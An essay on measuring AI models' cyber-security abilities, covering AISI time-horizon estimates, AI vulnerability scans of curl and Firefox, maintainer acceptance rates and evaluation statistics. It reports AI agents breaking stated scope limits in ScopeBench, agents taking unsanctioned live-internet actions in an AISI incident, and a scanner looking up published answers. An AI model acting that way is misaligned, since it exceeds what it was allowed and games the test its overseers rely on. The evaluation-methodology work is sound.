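In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or 2.8-fold growth per year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth per year. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, so no single model determines the trend. METR's results on software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

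Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but AISI couldn't measure their horizons precisely because it had too few long tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt. Testers need tasks that a model sometimes fails in order to find the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

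GPT-5.5 solved five of the six long tasks in every attempt under the token limit, and it solved the sixth in every attempt once AISI removed the limit. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare old and new models, and because success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what the models can do with more tokens.

The task lengths are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Few of the timings are for the six longest tasks, although those tasks most influence the estimates for the strongest models. Some tasks are also much easier or harder for a model than their length suggests. Similarly, FrontierCyber's difficulty labels did not predict which challenges the models would solve.

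Mythos Preview's success on all six long tasks is weak evidence that it could solve others of that length. If the six were a random sample of such tasks, the Wilson interval for the share it could solve would run from 61% to 100%. AISI would need more tasks of eight hours or longer to show that the model's horizon had reached eight hours.

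## Reports from use on real software and systems

Developers and security teams also use AI models to search software in daily use for flaws. Nobody knows how many flaws such software contains, so there is no way to calculate a success rate. Instead, the software's maintainers decide whether each finding is real. Two well-known results from 2026 seem to conflict. Claude Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, but 271 security bugs in the Firefox browser.

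### One confirmed flaw in curl

curl runs on phones, cars, games consoles and servers, in perhaps 30 billion installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview. After weeks of delay, someone who already had access scanned the code for him and sent a report on 6 May. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes what his team made of it.

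The scan covered 178,000 lines of curl's code. Several copies of the model read files in parallel, and the main session checked each suspected flaw against the source. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, three were false positives about limitations that curl's documentation already describes, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with very few false alarms.

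Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. Earlier AI tools, chiefly from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. He acknowledged that those tools had easier bugs to find because they came first. When readers asked what the scan cost, Stenberg (2026) replied that he didn't know and hadn't asked how many tokens the model used.

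### Later searches of curl

The next release of curl, on 24 June, fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities. AISLE had reported six of them, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*, one of his weekly emails. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* lists four of the 18 as medium severity and 14 as low.

AISLE (2026) credits the next most successful AI security company with three of the 18, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with one each. That leaves seven from other reporters. Nearly all the reports behind these fixes involved AI, as Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026* notes, so AISLE's tally doesn't show how many flaws each model found.

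Most of the 18 flaws were probably in the code when Mythos scanned it, since flaws in curl typically go unnoticed for years. If all 18 were, the scan found 1 in 18, or 6%. Its true sensitivity was probably lower, because curl also contained flaws that nobody had found by June.

On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then searched the code, and the next day Stenberg counted 29 reports from the company. Fort (2026) says in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that six of the 29 received CVE numbers, all of low severity. But Fort's dates show that AISLE reported three of those six after 25 August, so the company may have sent more than 29 reports in total. According to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*, the curl team had also paused its assessments before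 the September release, leaving a long queue of reports, mostly from AISLE. Six out of 29 is therefore not a reliable acceptance rate.

Three weeks after the empty result, Anthropic reported a flaw it had found with a new service called OSS Scanner. Stenberg writes that it was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023 and that the security team confirmed it within hours. He moved the next release forward to fix it, which implies that the flaw was already in released versions and had probably been there during the August searches. AISLE found more flaws than Anthropic's tools in August, but all six of its confirmed flaws were minor.

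### Hundreds of fixes in Firefox

Mozilla, which develops Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains where the 423 bugs came from. The three figures marked "about" are estimates, because Mozilla says only that 111 bugs split roughly into thirds.

| Source | Bugs fixed in April |
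|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mythos therefore found about 308 of the 423 bugs, or 73%, which is more than the widely quoted 271.

The increase had begun before Mozilla used Mythos. Earlier in the year, Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 of Firefox's C++ files with Claude Opus 4.6 and submitted 112 reports. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs Claude had found, including 22 security flaws.

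Mozilla then built its own search system, at first with Opus 4.6. Each job looked for bugs in one file, and the model wrote and ran test cases to check suspected bugs. Other parts of the system removed duplicates and tracked each bug until developers had fixed it. Firefox's monthly total rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March. When Mythos became available, Mozilla could put it straight into this system.

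Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It usually bases a high rating on signs of a memory error and doesn't build an exploit to check. A high rating doesn't mean that an attacker could take over a computer with that bug alone, because they would generally need to combine several bugs to get through Firefox's layers of defence. Mozilla's logs show that the models often tried one way of escaping the browser's sandbox that an earlier design change had blocked.

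### Why the results differ

Careful engineering does not by itself explain why the Mythos scan found only one flaw in curl, because many remained. The Mythos report took the view that years of testing had left little to find. It found no memory-safety flaws and credited curl's defences against them. But AISLE's six flaws in June included two memory errors, and the high-severity flaw in September was also a memory error. Careful engineering better explains why nearly all the flaws were minor.

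Firefox also has more places where an attacker can supply harmful input, because a browser runs code from any website a user visits, while curl mainly transfers data. This probably explains much of the gap between the two projects, but not the changes in results on curl. In November, OSS Scanner reported 45 possible vulnerabilities in curl, ten weeks after Mythos had found nothing more. Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic has said which model the service uses, so a better model, a better scaffold or a longer search could explain the change.

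The curl and Firefox searches also differed in scaffold and effort. The curl report describes checking suspected flaws by reading the code, while Mozilla's system could run test cases. Mozilla adjusted its system over months with help from Firefox engineers, and more than 100 people contributed code to the wider effort. AISLE had been searching curl since 2025, so it had experience with the code before its June and August results.

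Separating these causes would require running the same model on both programs with the same scaffold and token budget. Neither Stenberg nor Mozilla reports such a test.

### AISI's search of its own cloud platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how its engineers spent two weeks searching a staging copy of their research platform for misconfigurations. These are mistakes in how a system is set up, such as giving a user too much access. The copy had the same defences as the live platform but contained no real data. The engineers had built the platform themselves, so they could check each finding against both the code and the running system. They assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access.

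The simplest of the team's three methods was to have a coding agent review the source code. This produced the most reports rated high or critical, but also the most noise. An experienced engineer found that many of the problems were less serious than the model had rated them or impossible to exploit in practice. Some were deliberate design choices, and the model had missed protections elsewhere in the code. The method was the easiest to start but took the most staff time, because only the most experienced engineers could sort the important reports from the rest.

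The other two methods let a model work on the running system, either by itself or with a security researcher approving each action. Both found a sequence of five steps that gave an ordinary user access to other users' data. AISI's engineers thought routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it using less than £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. Those figures exclude staff time, which probably cost far more.

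The platform had working detection systems. A basic commercial alerting tool flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials.

AISI doesn't say how many reports each method produced or how many were wrong, so readers can't calculate precision or rank the models from the study. They also can't tell how many misconfigurations the models missed.

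### How many reports maintainers accept

The most detailed figures from 2026 come from curl. The table leaves out AISLE's August reports, which the team had not finished assessing.

| Source of reports | Issues reported | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos scan, May | 5 | 1 (20%) |
| Engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, June | 22 | 1 (5%) |
| All reporters, first week of August | 7 | 1 (14%) |
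| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 (11%) |

The June figure comes from Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, which says the engineer was working in cooperation with OpenAI. The August figure comes from Stenberg (2026), and the November figure comes from Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The samples are too small to rank the sources. Even for OSS Scanner, which has the largest sample, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 5% to 23%.

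Most of the rejected OSS Scanner reports still described something worth fixing. Of the 45, the team judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs at all and one to be completely wrong. The wrong one proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The service's precision was therefore 11% for vulnerabilities but 91% for real problems of any kind:

(5 + 36) / 45 = 91%

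The earlier Firefox search with Opus 4.6 shows a similar gap. About 20% of its 112 reports led to security fixes, while around 90% led to some kind of fix. Models usually found real bugs but often misjudged whether they were security problems. Stenberg says human reporters also struggle with that distinction.

AI reports were much less accurate a year earlier. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025* describes finishing a list of 809 possible issues from ZeroPath and AISLE, of which about 15% were real problems. Better models may explain much of the improvement, but ZeroPath and AISLE may also have filtered their list less strictly. Even the 11% for vulnerabilities is far above the 1.5% precision implied by AISLE's experiment on isolated functions, where models could not test whether the flaws they suspected were real.

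### The cost of checking

A higher acceptance rate does not reduce the work if the number of reports rises too. By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026). On one day that month it received 18 reports, as many as it would have received in two months two years earlier.

For each real flaw, the team has to verify the claim, judge its severity, write a fix, find when the flaw first appeared and publish an advisory. Stenberg doesn't give an average time per report, but the arrival rate limits how long the team can spend on each. In April, curl received a report every 20 hours, or 8.4 a week. Stenberg works about 50 hours a week, so if he handled every report himself and did nothing else, he would have about six hours for each.

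AI has made some of this work easier, because reports now often include code that reproduces the problem. But the reports are very long, and developers usually still had to write the fixes for OSS Scanner's findings themselves. When Stenberg described the results in November, 11 of the 41 real problems were still unfixed.

The volume of reports forced the curl project to change how it handles them. The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that its members could rest. Since 26 October, it has required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws before users receive a fix.

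### Maintainer acceptance as a measure

Maintainers know their software well and usually have no stake in which AI tool looks best. The flaws reported to them are new, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Each accepted report also leads to a fix, so acceptance measures a tool's value to defenders more directly than a benchmark score does.

Deciding whether a bug counts as a vulnerability is still a judgement, and the standard can change. In *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, Stenberg describes confirming a vulnerability one Friday afternoon and then deciding that it was just a bug. By November, curl had raised its requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities, which may have reduced OSS Scanner's acceptance rate. Maintainers also have a reason to reject borderline cases, because every new CVE makes security teams around the world check and update their systems. Stenberg doesn't want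 to cause that work for a flaw unlikely to harm anyone.

CVE counts are especially misleading when compared across projects. The curl project gives each vulnerability its own number, but Mozilla groups bugs it finds internally under shared numbers. In Firefox 150, three CVE numbers covered 316 bugs. By that count, Mozilla's internal searches would appear less productive than AISLE's June search of curl, which led to six.

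Fort's *"Mythos" at Home* relies on counts of CVE credits to compare AISLE and Anthropic. It reports that the companies earned three credits each in FreeBSD, and that AISLE earned five to Anthropic's one in an April release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Fort acknowledges that either company may have unpublished findings. The counts also leave out rejected reports and the effort spent on each search, so a company could earn more credits by searching longer or submitting more doubtful reports.

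Companies also choose which results to publicise and have little reason to report a search that found nothing. The Mythos scan of curl is a useful exception because Stenberg published the result himself, including the four rejected findings.

Acceptance can't measure sensitivity either, because maintainers judge only the flaws that someone reports. Later discoveries can show that a search missed something, as they did for curl, but they depend on how hard other people look. The same tool could therefore seem more thorough on a project that attracts little attention.

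## What an evaluation of security work needs to measure

The right measure depends on the decision it will inform. A government judging the most harm a model could do should look at its best result over many attempts, since an attacker can retry. A company that wants to leave a tool unattended needs to know how often it succeeds on every attempt at a task. A team choosing a code scanner needs its precision and the share of flaws it misses, both calculated for code where flaws are as rare as in the team's own.

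### One set of runs, different winners

Suppose two models each attempt 40 tasks five times. Model A always solves 20 of the tasks and never solves the other 20. Model B has a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Expected share solved at least once in five | 50% | 97% |
| Expected share solved in all five | 50% | 3% |

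Model B is the more dangerous attacker if it can retry freely, but Model A is the better tool to run unsupervised, provided its owner knows which tasks it can do. The average score doesn't show this difference.

Real models also rank differently when measured on consistency instead of average performance, although the clearest data comes from business software, not security. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-5.4 averaged 65.4% over 507 tasks and GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3%, but Astra passed 231 tasks in all 20 attempts, while GPT-5.4 passed only 128. Astra also ranked eighth of 18 models on cost per successful attempt, at $0.29, but second on cost per task passed every time, at $7.45.

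The score also depends on the formula. Kimi-K3, for example, scores 18% for success in all 20 attempts, but a direct count gives 13% (68 of 507 tasks). The higher figure probably comes from raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, which gives a task with 19 successes in 20 attempts a score of 36% instead of zero.

### When every attempt fails

If a model never succeeds, its best result is zero, but that may say little about the danger. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes a minimum set of figures to publish with such a result. They include the upper confidence limit on the success rate and a likelihood ratio, which shows how far n failures should lower the odds that the model has the ability:

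likelihood ratio = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

Here q₁ is the chance that one trial would succeed if the model had the ability, and q₀ is the chance if it did not. Suppose q₁ is 10% and q₀ is zero. Ten failures give a ratio of 0.35, so a tester who started with even odds should still put the chance that the model has the ability at 26%. After fifty failures, that chance would be about 0.5%.

Testers can estimate q₁ with a positive control, a case where they already know the ability is present. They also have to state what counts as a trial. If a tester spends a day adapting prompts to the model's replies, that is one campaign, and counting each prompt as a separate trial would make the result look much stronger than it is.

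### How many tasks and how many runs

The formula that Milletarì and Kundu give for the variance of an average score has two parts. Written out for T tasks with R runs each, it is

variance = (variance between tasks) / T + (variance within tasks) / (T × R)

The variance between tasks measures how much the true success rates differ. The variance within tasks is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the success rate on one task.

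Model A's variance of 0.25 is all between tasks, so its standard error depends on the number of tasks and is √(0.25/40), or 7.9 percentage points. Model B's variance is also 0.25 but is all within tasks, so its standard error depends on the total number of runs and is √(0.25/200), or 3.5 points. With 100 runs per task, Model B's standard error would fall to 0.8 points, while Model A's would stay at 7.9. The testers would need 160 tasks to halve Model A's standard error.

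The first part of the formula applies only when the score is used to estimate performance on tasks outside the test. If the 40 tasks are the only ones that matter, Model A's score is exact. Milletarì and Kundu also assume that testers draw the tasks independently from the kind of work they want to measure. More runs cannot correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks, and tasks built from the same few programs, like those in SRE-Bench, provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

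Repeated runs help less when more of the variance lies between tasks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured this share at 0.59 to 0.95 for several models on a coding benchmark. Even unlimited runs would cut the standard error of a single-run score by only 23% at a share of 0.59, since √0.59 is about 0.77, and by less than 3% at 0.95.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for security from a joint exercise by testers from the UK, the EU and Australia. The uncertainty in the average success rate fell over the first five runs per task and then levelled off. But the average does not show how often results varied between runs of the same task. Over ten runs per task on the capture-the-flag set InterCode, one model had mixed results on 39 of the 79 tasks and the other on 45.

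A single task, such as a cyber range, needs many more runs. To measure a success rate near 50% to within 10 points either way, with 95% confidence, a tester needs

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96 runs

Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 384.

Comparing two models requires less data if both attempt the same tasks, because task difficulty affects both scores and partly cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same split of variance to the difference between two models' scores. Suppose one model always solves 20 of 40 tasks, and another always solves those 20 and two more. Treating the scores as unrelated gives their five-point difference a standard error of 11 points, while comparing the models task by task gives 3.4 points.

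### What to record

The record of an evaluation should start with the model's version, the test date, the scaffold and its tools, and the token budget. For question-and-answer tests, Berriche and colleagues list nine more settings to record: the prompt template, chat formatting, decoding settings (such as temperature), maximum length, stop sequences, the rule for finding the answer, the scoring rule, the treatment of unreadable answers, and the method of averaging. They also keep the raw outputs so other researchers can apply a different scoring rule without rerunning the models.

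Evaluations should record the number of runs for each task and the result of every run. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend publishing the worst result, the variance and the frequency of security-critical failures alongside the average. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns against presenting the best of several attempts as a single attempt. Evaluations should also count server errors and blocked requests separately, because Erdem's study initially misclassified an outage as refusals.

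An evaluation should report cost, time and token use alongside the score. When Seah and colleagues removed a tool for running Python code, success rates fell only slightly because the models found other ways to run it, but token use on InterCode rose 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. A model that runs out of tokens might have failed anyway, and testing it with a larger budget shows whether the limit lowered its score. One model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but doubling its budget hardly improved its score.

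A test of flaw detection should include repaired versions of the vulnerable code. In *Beyond True or False* (2026), fewer than 30% of the responses from ten models contained correct reasoning about both versions. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) describes a detector that missed only 18 of 100 flaws but often could not distinguish vulnerable code from its repaired version. The paper defends this trade-off by arguing that a missed flaw may lead to a breach, while a false alarm only takes up an engineer's time. That argument weakens as reports accumulate, as they did for curl's maintainers, who had to stop accepting them for a month.

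Severity matters because ten trivial findings can be worth less than one serious one. SCONE-Bench, a test on programs that hold cryptocurrency, measures severity directly by adding up the simulated money a model steals, according to *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*. For ordinary software, testers must rely on severity ratings. They should also report whether each finding has a working confirmation, such as an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one.

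The record should include the age of the targets relative to the model's training data, which defences were active, and whether anyone was responding to the attack. On ExploitGym, built-in defences alone reduced the number of flaws that Claude Mythos Preview exploited from 157 to 45.

Testers need evidence from the trace, the full log of what the agent did, to show that a success came from the skill under test. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest planting canaries, random hidden values that an agent has no legitimate reason to read. If one turns up in an agent's work, the agent has reached a part of the system it should not have, and its score is unreliable. They also suggest having an agent try to cheat before the real test. If it has found no way to cheat after, say, $10,000 of computing, testers can treat the setup as secure enough, though a stronger agent might still find one.

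### Credit for part of an attack

Pass-or-fail scores cannot distinguish between models that never finish a task. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with DeepRed, a benchmark of ten deliberately vulnerable machines. DeepRed uses a public write-up of each challenge's solution to divide the challenge into checkpoints, such as identifying a service, recovering a password or gaining administrator access. A model's score is the share of checkpoints it reaches.

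Ten models attempted each machine three times, with up to 60 steps per run. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored highest, at 35%, and the weakest model scored 5%. No model fully solved any machine in preliminary tests, so pass-or-fail scoring might have given them all zero.

One AI model summarised each log and another decided which checkpoints the agent had reached. To test this, two people independently marked each of 60 runs. Their agreement averaged 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The best pair of AI models scored 0.72 against the human marks. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement with the human marks fell below zero whichever model was the judge, probably because the summaries had lost or distorted the evidence.

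Checkpoints can give agents credit for progress that doesn't lead to completing the task. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost. Some broke in as an ordinary user and searched for the final flag without trying to gain the administrator rights they needed.

Suppose a challenge has ten checkpoints. A model that stops after the fourth checkpoint in every run scores 40%. A model that completes the challenge in three runs out of ten, and reaches no checkpoints in the others, scores 30%. Partial scoring ranks the first model higher even though it never completes the challenge. Checkpoints taken from a write-up may also cover only one of several routes, so a model that takes another route gets too little credit.

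Publishing the rate of full success beside the partial score solves the first problem. It also helps if each checkpoint gives an attacker something useful. ExploitBench, for example, has five levels, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes the lowest level as mostly a test of reading the patch. In the benchmark's original results, most publicly available models could crash the program, but only Mythos Preview reached the top level, on 18 of 41 flaws. The lower levels would be useful as an early warning to someone watching for new dangers, while someone buying a tool to produce finished exploits would care mainly about the top one.

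### Staying within the authorised scope

Professional security testers work under an agreement that says which systems they may access and what they may do there. An AI agent that breaks the agreement may do something harmful or illegal, even if it finds a real flaw. In May 2026, Abdelnabi and colleagues wrote that no benchmark measured both how effective a security agent is and how safe it is to deploy.

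*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 30 web tasks, with and without a stated limit. In each task, the agent can capture the flag only by doing something the limit forbids, so a capture shows capability when no limit is stated and proves a violation when one is. In one task, the agent has to check whether an ordinary helpdesk account can read a restricted ticket, but must not change who owns any ticket. The agent may try to open the ticket, and when that fails, it should stop and say so.

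| Model | Tasks solved with no limit | Runs that stayed within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 34% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 55% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12% | 87% |

Opus was more capable than Sonnet and much better at respecting the limit. Trinity stayed within the limit most often, but perhaps partly because it was too weak to get far enough to break it. An evaluation therefore has to report capability and adherence separately.

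Captured flags revealed 227 violations in 1,440 runs with a limit. An AI judge that read the full traces reported 331 more, including 46 runs in which the agent obtained the flag by forbidden means but never submitted it. In a blind check of 100 runs, a human expert confirmed violations in 36 of the 50 runs where the judge had reported them and found none in the other 50. At that rate, about 240 of the 331 would be real.

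These figures probably overstate how often agents would break rules in practice, because the tasks offered no permitted way to succeed. Writing the limit as formal rules instead of a casual message made no consistent difference. Caldwell and colleagues advise against substituting wording for technical barriers and monitoring. Testers need such barriers too. In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

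### An invented scanner, worked through the record

Suppose a company wants an AI scanner to check its 10,000 source files every week without supervision. Past audits suggest about 50 of the files contain a flaw. The company tests the scanner on 100 vulnerable files from different projects, the repaired version of each, and 1,000 ordinary files that its reviewers believe are safe.

| Item | Entry in the record |
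|---|---|
| Setup | Model version, date, scaffold, tools, prompt and scoring rules |
| Runs | Five per file, 6,000 in total |
| Token budget | 200,000 per file; doubling it made no difference |
| Service failures | 40 runs ended in server errors, and the testers repeated them |
| Flaws found | 350 of 500 runs (70%) |
| Distribution | 55 flaws found in all five runs, 30 in two or three runs, 15 in none |
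| Severity | High-severity flaws found in 45 of 100 runs, others in 305 of 400 |
| Repaired twins | False alarms in 150 of 500 runs |
| Ordinary files | False alarms in 100 of 5,000 runs (2%) |
| Working confirmation | Produced for 80% of real findings and 2% of false alarms |
| Trace | In 25 more runs, the scanner looked up the published answer, and the testers gave no credit |
| Age of targets | All flaws published after the model's training data ended |
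| Defenders | None, because the scanner works on copies of the company's own code |
| Scope | Two runs tried to contact a live server |
| Cost and time | $0.50 and two minutes per file |

The 70% has a standard error of 3.7 points after allowing for differences between flaws, so its 95% confidence interval is about 63% to 77%.

In the first weekly scan, the company can expect 35 real findings and 199 false alarms, a precision of 15%. At half an hour each, checking them would take 117 hours. If the scanner reports only flaws for which it has a working confirmation, 28 real findings and about four false alarms remain. Precision rises to 88% and checking takes 16 hours, but the scanner now misses 22 of the 50 flaws.

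The other entries also change the decision. The scanner finds fewer than half of the high-severity flaws, so a clean report is poor evidence that the code is safe. Running it five times and combining the results would find 85% of the flaws instead of 70%, but would cost five times as much and produce up to five times as many false alarms. Results on the repaired twins suggest that after the company fixes the first 28 files, the next scan will wrongly flag about eight of them before confirmation. At the observed rate of two scope violations in 6,000 runs, a scan of 10,000 files would produce about three a week, so the company should cut off the scanner's access to live systems before using it.

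Based on these results, the company could use the scanner with confirmation as an extra check at $5,000 a scan, but it should not rely on the scanner alone to decide which code is safe. The same results would lead to a different conclusion about an attacker, who could run the scanner five times on someone else's code and would need only one of the flaws it found.

Once the scanner is in use, the company won't know how many flaws its code contains. It can still estimate precision by checking a random sample of reports. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* did this with up to 300 reports for each tool and project, although an AI model checked them. The share of missed flaws is harder to estimate. One way is to occasionally plant known flaws in a copy of the code and count how many the scanner finds.

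### Objections to measuring this much

An obvious objection is that these evaluations are expensive to run. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* reports that CyberGym's original evaluation took more than $40,000 in model fees and 1,000 hours on high-end processors. At the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy range, 96 runs would cost about $16,000. Tasks also take a long time to prepare. Each of the 40 real web vulnerabilities in CVE-Bench took between 5 and 24 hours of work.

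Testers can reduce the cost by dividing their budget well between tasks and runs. For a fixed budget, the variance of the average is lowest when

R = √[(variance within tasks × cost of a new task) / (variance between tasks × cost of a run)]

Suppose the variance within tasks is a quarter of the variance between them. If a new task costs $1,000 to build and a run costs $10, five runs per task is best. If a run costs $160, the formula gives 1.25 runs per task, so most of the money should go on new tasks. This applies only to estimating an average. A company that needs to know whether a tool works every time still has to pay for repeated runs, but it can limit them to the few tasks it cares about. Smaller tests can also be cheap, and running all ten models once on all ten DeepRed machines cost about $70.

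Another objection is that fresh tests have to stay secret, which prevents outsiders from checking them. Berriche and colleagues could find wrong official answers only because the questions were public. Testers can partly remedy this by publishing the settings and scoring code immediately, giving independent reviewers access to the private tasks, and releasing the tasks and traces when the tasks are retired. Outsiders would then find errors, though some only after retirement.

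Renewing a test also makes it hard to compare results over time, because a lower score may mean the new tasks are harder. Abdelnabi and colleagues still want the tasks to change as security does, much as the basket of goods in a consumer price index changes with what people buy. To keep results comparable, they suggest a stable set of tasks alongside a live set drawn from recent flaws and competitions.

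Testers can link the two sets by running some of the same older models on both. If models that scored around 60% on the stable set score around 48% on the live set, the live tasks are probably about 12 points harder for models of that ability. If a newer model improves much more on the stable set than on the live set, it may have seen the stable set's answers in training. Testers have to make these comparisons before developers withdraw the older models.
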